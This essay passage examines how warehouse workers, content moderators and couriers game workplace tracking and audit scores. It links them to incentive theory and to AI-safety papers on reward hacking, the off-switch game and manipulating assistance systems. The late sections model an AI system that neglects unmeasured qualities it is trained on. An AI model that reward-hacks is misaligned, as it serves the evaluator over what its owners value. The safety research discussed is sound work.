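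Workers use other tricks to get a few minutes' rest. Some pickers open a menu screen before going to the toilet, because time on that screen doesn't count toward the gap since their last scan. Neighboring stowers cover for each other by walking over and scanning an item at the empty station, which takes about 30 seconds. The record then shows the absent worker as still working, although the two of them have stowed no more than before. Amazon needs to notice people who aren't working, but a measure that pushes someone to arrange cover for a three-minute toilet break flags the wrong behavior.

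Workers who used false GPS locations to clock in from outside the building are harder to sympathize with. They were claiming pay for time they weren't there, and Amazon could learn from it only that its clock-in app was easy to fool.

Equipment faults cause some lost time. One worker said that when a conveyor stopped, the missed shipments counted against her. Scanners also logged people out mid-task. The worker then has to persuade a manager to correct the record, and success depends partly on how well the two get along. The software once recorded an hour's break that one interviewee hadn't taken, and she considered herself lucky that her managers believed her.

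According to one worker, managers also hide hours in the system to improve their own figures for items processed per hour of labor. Anyone at head office who relies on these numbers is using data that both workers and managers have reasons to adjust.

### Do tricks express consent?

Cheon and Erickson found little sign of workers acting together against the tracking. People learned tricks online but mostly used them alone. The software measures each person separately, the pace and layout leave little chance to talk, and Amazon closely watches attempts to organize. Cheon and Erickson contrast this with earlier research by Craig Gent, which described a small group of workers who coordinated slowdowns.

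Their finding is narrower than it may sound. Stowers who cover for each other are cooperating, if only in pairs, and workers have acted together in other ways. The Senate staff note that safety concerns helped drive union campaigns at Amazon warehouses in several states, including New York, Kentucky and Missouri. A study that recruits individuals from online forums is also more likely to uncover personal tricks than a plan that a group has good reason to keep quiet.

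Drawing on Michael Burawoy's account of the factory quota as a game, Cheon and Erickson also argue that most tricks express consent as well as resistance. A picker who reprints barcodes to reach a high rate is deceiving the software but still playing for the target that management set. They distinguish this from quietly breaking a rule, such as by sitting on a case of water at a workstation, and from refusing to play at all, such as by hiding in the restroom.

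The argument explains why a clever trick can be satisfying even when it helps the company, but fear explains at least as much of why workers use such tricks. Workers who chase a target to keep their jobs haven't necessarily accepted the target. Burawoy's machinists could earn extra money by beating the quota, whereas workers told the Senate staff that higher rates brought them no bonus or promotion. The worker with the printer used tricks because they were worried about the rate. An Amazon report from October 2020 linked discipline for slow work to "stress and fear of being terminated".

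Amazon also provides games that run on workstation screens and advance as the worker speeds up. Through its internal auditing software, it told supervisors that people who used the games became 20% more productive over time. Some warehouses held "power hours" with prizes for speed, although company policy forbids gifts that encourage employees to work faster.

If most tricks keep rates high, they make faults in the target harder to see, because a manager who sees a high rate has little reason to ask how the worker achieved it.

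### Injuries

Some workarounds bypass safety rules rather than the tracking. Workers told the Senate staff that they skipped steps such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy box, because these took too long. One said that nobody could take the time to lift the way Amazon's training videos showed. If workers can meet the rate only by lifting unsafely, the rate is a misaligned objective, whatever the company intended.

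The committee calculated injury rates from the records that companies send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The records cover injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to time off or lighter duties. The figures below are injuries per 100 full-time workers, and 2023 is the latest year in the committee's data.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers |
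|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The average injury rate for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses, those with 1,000 or more workers, but only 40% of its own warehouses are that large. It also runs 168 of the 255 American warehouses of that size, so the comparison is largely with its own warehouses. Amazon points out that its rate has fallen by more than a quarter since 2019, but the 2019 rate was unusually high. In each year from 2017 to 2023, its injury rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses combined.

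These figures can't show that speed is the cause, because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in many ways. The company's own researchers had much better data.

### What Amazon's researchers found

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell 40% below their 2019 level. A team called Project Soteria investigated why, using 28 weeks of records on about 423,000 employees to test 42 possible factors.

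Soteria found that higher work rates correlated with more injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slow work. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team recommended keeping the pause on discipline and giving workers more time off. Senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries.

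The evidence suggests a causal link but is far from conclusive. The pandemic changed many other things, and Austin Nichols, who later reviewed the work for Amazon, testified that Soteria might not have properly separated their effects. The doubling after a warning could also reflect reverse causation, if some people were already in pain and were warned because it had slowed them down.

The Soteria team then looked for ways to raise the pace without raising injuries. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour if Amazon filled every post and increased unpaid time off more than sixfold. The same plan called for many more warnings, even though the team had just linked warnings to injuries.

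In a small 2021 trial at one warehouse in Washington State, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal injuries, such as strained backs and shoulders, fell by half. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 at first but ended above 300. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this program permanent.

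Another team, Project Elderwand, tried to set a safe limit for pickers in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to the worker. It settled on 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift to protect the lower back. The average picker was doing 2,398, and at some sites the number passed 3,000. Elderwand estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. It also estimated that every extra 100 items raises the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would imply a reduction of only about 4%.

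Under the Elderwand proposal, the screen would stop assigning work to pickers who were going too fast to stay within the limit. Amazon dropped the idea after a small test, saying the software couldn't enforce the limit. The committee replies that Amazon could simply have lowered the expected rate.

In 2022 Soteria suggested adding 10 to 15 seconds between robot arrivals. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked a separate group of economists and engineers, called Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion, finding that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon abandoned the plan to slow the robots.

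Core AI acknowledges serious gaps in its report. It didn't know what rates workers were supposed to reach, and it couldn't follow individuals over time to see who had slowed down after getting hurt. The tricks Cheon and Erickson describe create another problem, which nobody in this dispute seems to have raised. A picker who swaps a long route for a short one records a high rate without moving any faster. If enough people do this, high recorded rates will look safer than working fast actually is.

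Amazon's lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee that Core AI had exposed flaws in Soteria's methods. They may be right about the proposal to slow the robots, but those findings can't explain why managers rejected the earlier recommendations two years before Core AI reported. According to the documents from 2020, the reason was productivity and delivery times.

### What regulators knew and could do

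Safety inspectors already suspected that the pace was injuring people. OSHA had recommended that several Amazon warehouses reduce repetitive movements and add rest breaks. But its maximum fine was a little over $16,000 per serious violation, and a company that contests a citation doesn't have to fix the hazard while the case is pending. Washington State issued four citations in 2021 and 2022, some accusing Amazon of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and a judge overturned the citations in 2024. The state said it planned to challenge that decision.

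OSHA's main obstacle, then, was its weak powers. Washington's inspectors used theirs but couldn't defend the result before a judge. The Senate staff at first lacked information, because they didn't know that Amazon had studied the question. They learned of Soteria and Elderwand from an Amazon employee's testimony in the Washington case. Amazon then handed over eight documents that the staff could identify by name, but no internal emails. The committee couldn't order Amazon to slow down, but it could publish its findings and recommend new laws, including a federal version of the warehouse quota laws that four states had passed.

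None of these bodies seems to have examined the workarounds. The Senate staff read an Amazon workers' forum on Reddit but cited it as evidence of targets and speed contests.

In France, workers' complaints led to an inspection of the measurements. The data protection regulator, CNIL, began investigating Amazon after press reports and complaints from employees, according to HR Law Canada's *Amazon subsidiary in France fined €32 million for excessive employee surveillance practices*. It inspected Amazon's French offices and two warehouses in November 2019. The procedure took four years, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), and CNIL announced a fine of €32 million in January 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that CNIL objected to the tracking of inactive scanners, the measurement of scanning speed and the storage of every worker's data for 31 days. Amazon disagreed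 and later appealed.

In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reduced the fine to €15 million. The court annulled part of CNIL's decision, according to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court agreed that Amazon had failed to justify keeping all the data for 31 days, but it accepted three measurements that CNIL had ruled illegal. One records when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes, and another covers the time just before and after breaks.

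The third measurement, which Amazon calls "stow machine gun", flags items that a stower scans less than 1.25 seconds apart. CNIL had treated it as excessive monitoring of speed. The court saw it as a way to find storage errors and held that it didn't force anyone to work at a particular pace.

CNIL had the information and the power to impose a large fine, but data protection law focused its inquiry on whether Amazon needed to collect and keep the data, not on whether the expected pace was safe. The court's view of the 1.25-second alert is reasonable but incomplete. An implausibly fast pair of scans may well mean that an item is on the wrong shelf, but it may also mean that a stower is batching identical books to improve an average. An Amazon manager who gets such an alert could correct the stock record, warn the stower or ask whether the scanning sequence makes sense for ten copies of the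 same book.

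## Content moderators: workarounds against accuracy and speed scores

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break the platform's rules. Many work for outsourcing companies, and software sends them posts and times their decisions. Accuracy is harder to measure than speed, because two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is racist. Companies therefore also score moderators on how often a second person agrees with them.

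### From the queue to the score

The most detailed account of this process, *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. The review software gave one of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, posts in no particular order. He decided whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. He spent less than 30 seconds on each and handled up to 400 a day. He had no quota, but managers wanted an explanation when his daily count fell into the 200s.

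Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of them for an audit. A quality analyst at Cognizant judged these posts again, and Facebook staff rechecked some of the analyst's decisions. The "accuracy" score measured how often the auditors agreed with Miguel. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Facebook's target was 95%, but the Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

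With such a small sample, luck matters a lot. If the audit covers 55 decisions, two disagreements give a score of 96.4% and three give 94.5%. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run would miss the target in about half of all weeks. Even one who agrees 97% of the time would miss it in more than one week in five.

Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed 11 current and former TikTok workers in London, where the target rose from 1,000 videos a day to 172 an hour, with accuracy above 90%. That leaves about 21 seconds per video. Moderators have to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed, so even if they decide instantly, they can't both follow this rule and meet the target when videos average more than 42 seconds.

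A TikTok moderator in Colombia had a target of 900 videos a day, according to TBIJ's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). Moderators who worked too slowly or returned late from a break could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. Another Colombian moderator, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, complained that managers demanded more speed while punishing people for missing a quality standard that changed every month.

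In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), Christopher Gray, a former Facebook moderator in Dublin, said that team leaders set daily plans that came to 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook has denied that its contractors enforce quotas. In *Who moderates my social media?*, Ahmad (2023) found that suppliers' contracts with social media companies in India set targets for quantity and time. Moderators who kept missing targets were warned, then moved to simpler work, and finally dismissed.

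### When the wrong decision scores better

Miguel called the accuracy figure "fake". He said that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious heroin sale, the score would count that as correct. The score also counts a moderator's correct decision as an error when the auditor is wrong.

Suppose an audit covers 60 posts, including five friendly jokes that the rules allow. The auditor wrongly wants four of the jokes removed but judges all the other posts correctly. One moderator follows the rules perfectly, while another has noticed the auditor's habit and removes all five jokes.

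| | Moderator who follows the rules | Moderator who predicts the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60 of 60 (100%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |
| Agreement with the auditor | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) |
| 95% target | Missed | Met |

Moderators don't know which posts the auditor will see, so the second moderator has to remove every joke of this kind. In a week of 1,500 posts with the same mix, that moderator would wrongly remove 125.

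Having to pick a reason for removal can give moderators an incentive to leave up posts that they think the auditor will probably remove. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 35% chance that the auditor will remove a post as hate speech, a 25% chance that the auditor will remove it as bullying, and a 40% chance that the auditor will leave it up. Leaving it up gives the moderator the best chance of matching the auditor's decision, even though the estimated chance of removal is 60%.

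These examples leave out appeals and Facebook's checks on the auditors, which could correct some mistakes. But staff in Phoenix could easily repeat the same mistakes. After mass shootings, managers posted conflicting instructions about which videos to remove. One team leader invented a rule that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators tried to agree on difficult posts and sometimes settled on the wrong answer.

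It's much harder to find a moderator who admits to knowingly giving a wrong answer to match the auditor. Miguel distrusted the score but still applied the policy diligently. The incentive is clear, but nobody seems to know how often moderators act on it.

### Disputing the audit

The evidence that moderators dispute their scores is much better. In Phoenix, they called a successful appeal "getting the point back", and they had reason to appeal every error because their jobs were at stake. Cognizant later made appealing harder by requiring a policy specialist to approve each appeal before the analyst saw it.

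Some moderators also lobbied the analysts in person, which was against the rules. One analyst, Randy, said moderators confronted him in the parking lot five or six times in a year and threatened to beat him up. He began bringing a gun to work. An analyst who gives in to threats changes the score without improving anyone's decisions.

An ordinary appeal can show that a rule is unclear, but only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising issues with Facebook, apparently to avoid annoying the client. Facebook sometimes took so long to decide a final appeal that Cognizant fired the moderator first.

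A former moderator at TikTok in London, whom Gebrekidan calls Julius, said disagreements had begun to trigger a performance improvement plan automatically. He described the plan as a way to get rid of people who scored below 90% at least three times in a row. Moderators also compete for bonuses, and he said a 0.2% lead could decide who got one. If TikTok audited as many decisions as Facebook did in Phoenix, 0.2% over six months would be about three decisions.

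### Skipping the slow items

The clearest workaround comes from India. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators for *To let content be or not be* (2025) and watched some of them work over screen-share. These moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds if they took no breaks, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

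One 28-year-old moderator worked for an Indian platform whose software needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream, but four to "de-rank" a post, which makes it less visible. To save time, she skipped items flagged for de-ranking. Some of these were impersonations, which often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. Other moderators avoided the extra steps by removing posts that they should only have de-ranked.

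This is a system failure, because the platform wanted neither the wrong removals nor the skipped posts. An audit of completed decisions could catch the wrong removals but would miss the skipped posts, because skipping leaves no decision to check. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) recommends making each action take a similar number of steps.

They also watched a moderator delete every word that the software had highlighted in yellow, without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to do this, so it was hardly resistance, but it saved time and meant that the human check added almost nothing to the software's output.

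### Rationing distressing material

Moderators also need time away from images of murder and abuse. TikTok offers its London staff wellness sessions and therapy apps, but one moderator said that time spent on these doesn't count as productive and that even a trip to the bathroom lowers the score. In the United States, *Young et al v. ByteDance Inc. et al amended complaint* similarly alleges that the software flags moderators as not reviewing if they pause for a couple of minutes after a graphic video.

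If these accounts are accurate, the target discourages moderators from using the support the company provides to protect them. Some take breaks anyway. Sofia, a moderator in London, said she usually spends some time away from the computer when she feels overwhelmed. This is a sensible way to limit exposure, but not much of a workaround if the software records the pause and lowers her score.

In Phoenix, moderators had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day for recovering from traumatic posts. Hundreds of people shared a few restroom stalls, so many used this time to go to the restroom when the lines were shorter. Managers noticed and banned the practice. Cognizant eventually let staff use a restroom on another floor, but getting there took up much of a break.

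### Errors in the training data

A moderator's mistake can affect more than one post, because companies use moderators to check and train automated systems. TBIJ (2023) interviewed a moderator for the dating app Bumble who had to check whether messages and images flagged by software were abusive. His target was 100 reports an hour, or 36 seconds each. In India, Monsumi Murmu reviews at least 800 videos and images a day to train moderation software, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*.

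Moderation software of this kind learns from labels, which are people's decisions about example posts. In the audit example above, the second moderator's labels are 91.7% correct overall but wrong for every friendly joke. Software trained on them would probably learn to remove such jokes. If the company tested the software against the same moderator's labels, it would appear to work well.

Companies can reduce random errors by asking several people to label the same post. If three moderators each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But this doesn't help if all three are trying to match the same mistaken auditor.

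The yellow highlights could cause a similar problem. If moderators delete whatever the software flags and the company uses those deletions as new training data, every flag will appear correct. Chatterjee and colleagues observed the deletions but not any retraining, so the effect on training data is an inference. Nobody seems to have measured how much scoring damages training data.

Automation often leaves human moderators the most complex and distressing cases, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, which cites research by Sarah Roberts, who wrote an early book on commercial moderation. Good judgment matters most in these cases, and moderators and auditors are most likely to disagree about them.

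### Disputes over replacement by AI

TikTok's moderators in London have been fighting the company over whether software should replace them. In June 2025 TikTok said it would expand its British workforce to 3,000. In August it announced up to 500 job cuts, all in its moderation and user safety department, and by November more than 400 people had lost their jobs. About 500 workers were in the group seeking union recognition, and one of them accused TikTok of repeatedly delaying the ballot, perhaps because it was planning to close offices.

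TikTok presented the cuts as a way to improve efficiency and safety. Its press office has also argued that AI spares people from traumatic material. Gebrekidan, whose research a technology workers' union supported, calls this an excuse for moving the work to contractors in countries with lower wages, such as Portugal. Both could be partly right, since software can handle the easier posts while contractors take the rest. Figures for how many posts and hours went to contractors before and after the cuts would help settle the matter, but neither side seems to have published them.

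A London moderator called Boris said that AI couldn't do the job and that users were already complaining about graphic videos and pornography in their feeds. He had a job to protect, and his account covers only the software in use in 2025, not later systems. But moderators see mistakes that a company could miss if it tested its software only against their audited labels. A company that lays off its moderators loses that information, and its new software may have learned from their distorted decisions.

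The job losses extend beyond London. In Behind the "For You" (2026), a moderator using the name Lúcio describes many waves of layoffs during four years at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and its contractors.

### Confidentiality agreements

Evidence of workarounds is far scarcer for moderators than for drivers or warehouse workers. Researchers could search nearly a million forum posts by Uber drivers, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues had 16 interviews. Ahmad, who also studied Indian moderators with Martin Krzywdzinski, interviewed nine for her own research and found little open resistance. Most said they had to adapt to distressing material, and some approached managers individually about pay.

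Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on a much larger group, 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, but it concentrates on how the work harms them rather than on how they get around their targets. Testimony about the targets can also be imprecise. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that one moderator told Equidem he handled 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so he may have been describing just part of the work.

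Confidentiality agreements are one reason for the lack of evidence. Ahmad found that Indian moderators had to sign them when they were hired, and that suppliers used job titles such as "system analyst", which made moderators hard to find. In Phoenix, agreements barred moderators from even acknowledging that Facebook was the client. Moderators there also had to leave their phones in lockers and couldn't bring pens or paper to their desks.

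Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because moderators see users' private information and angry users might come looking for them. But the same rules prevent a moderator from showing an outsider a post, the instruction that applied to it and the auditor's mistake. Without all three, an outsider can't easily tell whether a low score reflects bad work or a bad audit.

Official visits are a poor way to learn about workarounds. When Facebook invited Newton to the Phoenix site, he interviewed five volunteers while their boss sat beside them. They said they felt safe and supported. That may have been true, but none of them was likely to explain how to cheat the accuracy score in front of their boss.

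Former Facebook moderators in Tampa gave interviews in 2019 despite having signed 14-page agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Report reveals desperate working conditions of Facebook moderators*. Other moderators have begun to do research themselves, including members of the African Content Moderators Union who helped write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025).

Even without confidentiality agreements, moderators would have reason to keep quiet about workarounds, because admitting that they skipped harmful posts means admitting that they left them online. Drivers risk less by explaining how to get a better fare, since they may only find that they can no longer use the trick.

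## What a workaround can reveal about the system's objective

Drivers, pickers and moderators shifted effort toward whatever the software counted. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom explained why people do this, long before apps managed workers.

### Effort that nobody measures

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees an imperfect measure of some of them. Pay has a fixed part and a part that rises with the measured result. In the simplest version, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so working harder at one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. People don't mind a certain amount of work, so on a fixed wage they do that much and divide it as the employer asks.

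Suppose a courier divides effort between speed, which the app measures, and care, which it doesn't. Let *T* be total effort and let the courier's personal cost be (*T* − 8)²/2, which is lowest at 8 units. On a fixed wage the courier supplies 8 units, and the company asks for 4 of each. The company then adds a bonus of 1 for each unit of speed. Because care earns no bonus, the courier moves all the effort into speed and increases it to 9 units, beyond which another unit would cost more than the bonus. If the value of the work is speed multiplied by care, it falls from 16 to 0, even though the courier is working harder and measured speed has risen from 4 to 9.

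Real couriers would rather not crash, so they would still take some care. Rewarding one task can even help the other if doing the first makes the second easier. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for the same effort, a flat wage may be the best contract, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

Every measure of work is incomplete, so some gaming is normal. The Amazon picker who chose chocolate bars before popcorn machines showed that the rate ignores size, but this does not show that the rate hurts anyone.

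The same mathematics applies to software that a developer trains to score well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI system whose behavior depends partly on its evaluator and partly on what its owner values. A quality that the evaluator measures gets a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is its value to the owner, *r* is the evaluator's weight and λ is the evaluator's influence. An unmeasured quality gets (1 − λ)*w*. If λ is 0.6 and *r* and *w* are both 1, the measured quality gets a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one gets 0.4.

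Wang and Huang argue that developers can often inspect the evaluator and calculate before release which qualities the system will neglect. A company could try something similar with the scores it uses to manage people. But it would first need a list of the qualities that matter, and the calculation wouldn't cover any quality missing from that list. Workers who deal with the consequences may be the first to notice the omission.

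### How far evasion should change an inspector's mind

Suppose an inspector is considering 1,000 delivery time limits and expects 20% of them to be unsafe, meaning that drivers can't reliably meet them without speeding or skipping safety steps. Drivers evade 60% of the unsafe limits, but they also evade 30% of the safe ones, to rest or to earn more. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a limit is unsafe once the inspector has seen evasion:

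P(unsafe | evasion) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 33%

Evasion should make the inspector more suspicious, but two in three evaded limits are still safe. Evasion is much stronger evidence of an unsafe limit when it clusters on routes where drivers seem unable to meet the limit and when it costs them money. Suppose this pattern occurs with 40% of the unsafe limits and only 4% of the safe ones.

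| What the inspector sees | Unsafe limits (200) | Safe limits (800) | Chance that such a limit is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evasion | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Evasion that clusters and costs drivers money | 80 | 32 | 71% |

How strongly a workaround suggests an unsafe limit depends on how much more common it is under unsafe limits than under safe ones. Evasion of any kind is twice as common under unsafe limits, whereas costly, clustered evasion is ten times as common. If an inspector visited only the 112 limits with costly, clustered evasion, most visits would find an unsafe limit, but the inspector would miss 120 of the 200 unsafe limits.

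These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the smallest of them. If costly, clustered evasion occurred with 10% of safe limits instead of 4%, the 71% would fall to 50%. An inspector therefore needs to know how often workers evade safe limits, which studies of aggrieved workers rarely measure.

### Why a copied trick counts once

If the odds that a limit is unsafe start at 1 to 4, and each driver who independently evades it doubles them, three such drivers bring the odds to 8 to 4, a chance of 67%. Five would bring the chance to 89%.

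Now suppose that one driver found the trick and the other two copied it from a forum, and would have done so whether or not the limit was safe. Their copying adds no evidence, so the chance that the limit is unsafe stays at 33%. Real copying usually falls between these cases, because people have more reason to adopt a trick when they need it. If each of the other two drivers had a 90% chance of copying it under an unsafe limit and a 60% chance under a safe one, then all three using the trick would put the chance that the limit is unsafe at 53%.

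In an extreme case, a dispatcher near Detroit wrote that everyone signed out of Amazon's safety app at 11 a.m. A hundred log-outs at that hour could reflect a single instruction. They would be good evidence about the contractor and would show how many vans were on the road unmonitored, but an inspector shouldn't count them as a hundred drivers' separate judgments of the route.

People can also act together because acting alone isn't worthwhile. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, study victims deciding whether to report an abuser. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, each victim has more reason to report if others do too, and the reports can become almost uninformative. Drivers who switch off their apps at an airport have a similar reason to coordinate when there are few passengers. Each driver's log-off then mainly shows that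 the driver expected the others to log off too.

### When an intervention carries information about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI safety, models a robot that has good reason to learn from being stopped. The robot is programmed to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

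Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she knows her own interests, she will permit the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10). The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's choice contains information about the goal.

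This works only if the human's choice depends on the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a deliberate press of the switch with a lightning strike, which would stop the robot but give it no information about the goal. They also say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a toddler a big red off switch. In the example, if the human makes the right choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4, which beats acting at once only if *p* is above 60%. A robot that is already certain of the goal gains nothing by waiting, even if the human always chooses correctly.

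A courier who can refuse a route has something like an off switch, but the dispatch software serves the company, and the courier refuses routes based on their own interests. In the table, the same figures now represent the value of a route to the company.

| The courier's refusals | Average value to the company if the software lets the courier decide | Better than sending every route (2)? |
|---|---|---|
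| All the bad routes and no good ones | 6 | Yes |
| All the bad routes and half of the good ones, which are tiring | 3 | Yes |
| Half of all routes, whatever their value | 1 | No |
| Only the good routes, because they pay the courier least | −4 | No |

A courier who turns down tiring routes is acting partly out of self-interest, but the company still gains by paying attention. How much it gains depends on how far their interests overlap. Both lose from a crash, but a low fare saves the company money at the courier's expense. A refusal over safety is therefore usually better evidence about the company's own goal than a refusal over pay.

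Sometimes the company profits from the danger. If a route makes money only because couriers run red lights, the company has no reason of its own to treat a courier's refusal to run them as a correction, but a safety regulator does. The original game includes only one human and leaves adding a second to future work, so it can't be used to decide whose interests should count. But a target that depends on dangerous driving is misaligned even if it is profitable.

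When a machine serves several people with different goals, some of them may gain by misleading it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a small simulation, where a person could sometimes get a better result from a standard learning method by acting against their own preferences. The paper also found that misleading the machine becomes less attractive when people have to live with their choices for long enough. If pretending to prefer a worse job costs a courier $20 a day and could bring in at most $100 later, it stops being worthwhile after five days. Kejo, the Jakarta driver who went about a week without work while rejecting food orders, therefore probably did prefer carrying passengers.

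The worker also has to know something that the machine doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that a machine gains nothing by waiting for a human if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each side knows something different, the best plan may be to ask only some of the time. In one example, an assistant has code to delete files but doesn't know which version of the operating system the human is running. If the assistant always asks first, the average value is 1. If it runs older code immediately, which at worst fails harmlessly, and asks only about newer code, which could crash the computer, the average value is 1.75.

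Dispatch software may have the location of every order but no record that a staircase is icy. If a courier refuses an order because of the ice, the company can learn something that was not in its data. It learns less from a refusal over the fare, which it set itself, although it may not know what the courier's fuel costs.

### Gaming as something to defend against

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who can spend money or effort to change what the Jury sees. In the paper's example, a school selects children by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success, but parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The Jury has to choose a rule that will still be accurate after people have responded to it.

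Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place at a school, a place is worth $200 to a family, and each book costs $4. No family will buy more than 50 books, so the school can raise the requirement to 150. It then admits the same children it would have admitted without gaming. But a family that started with 120 books must spend $120 on 30 more to get a place that its child already deserved.

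In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average of such costs to deserving people the "social burden". They prove that, under broad assumptions about the cost of gaming, whenever an institution gains accuracy by defending itself this way, the burden increases. The increase can be larger for disadvantaged groups, which they illustrate with American credit scores. They criticize earlier work for considering only the institution's side.

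The warehouse equivalent would be managers raising the pick rate because they expected pickers to swap long routes for short ones. A picker who had never swapped a route would then have to start or risk a warning. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that its own method can likewise force people who would otherwise have behaved honestly to choose between manipulating the system and being misjudged. Setting targets in anticipation of evasion also makes evasion less informative. If nearly everyone has to evade a target, whether or not it is safe, an inspector learns almost nothing from seeing someone do so.

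Defending a rule against gaming makes sense when the institution knows what it wants and people are faking it, as when a driver hides from a passenger to collect a cancellation fee. However, Hardt and colleagues assume that each person has a correct classification and that the institution's only difficulty is finding it. Under that assumption, gaming can distort the measurement but can never show that the institution is pursuing the wrong target.

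*Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) drops part of this assumption. In its model, an institution doesn't know which measures matter and learns by watching what happens when people try to improve them. Suppose a university finds that students whose parents drive expensive cars tend to do well, so it favors applicants whose parents drive them. Families start renting expensive cars for the visit day, the car stops predicting success, and the university learns to ignore it. If the university rewards school grades instead, and improving grades makes people better students, grades keep predicting success.

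The university learns only because it sees how students later perform. It also needs the changes to be genuine, since a student who cheats on an exam hasn't learned the subject. The same conditions apply in a warehouse. A company that compared scan rates with the number of orders it filled correctly might discover that a high scan rate no longer predicted correctly filled orders. But reprinted barcodes could make the location scan look worthless even though it is a useful check. If two measures always change together, the institution can't tell which one matters.

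### Tests for an informative workaround

An inspector or manager can start by asking what the worker gave up to use the workaround. A driver who gives up a bonus to avoid a route has little to gain by exaggerating its dangers. The drivers at Reagan National profited from logging off, so their log-offs were poor evidence that anything was unsafe. But the log-offs did expose a flaw in the surge fee, so a company looking for design faults should study profitable workarounds too. Giving up money shows that a worker is sincere, but the worker may still be mistaken or may be objecting to something other than danger. The #DeclineNow campaigners, for example, gave up orders in a dispute over pay.

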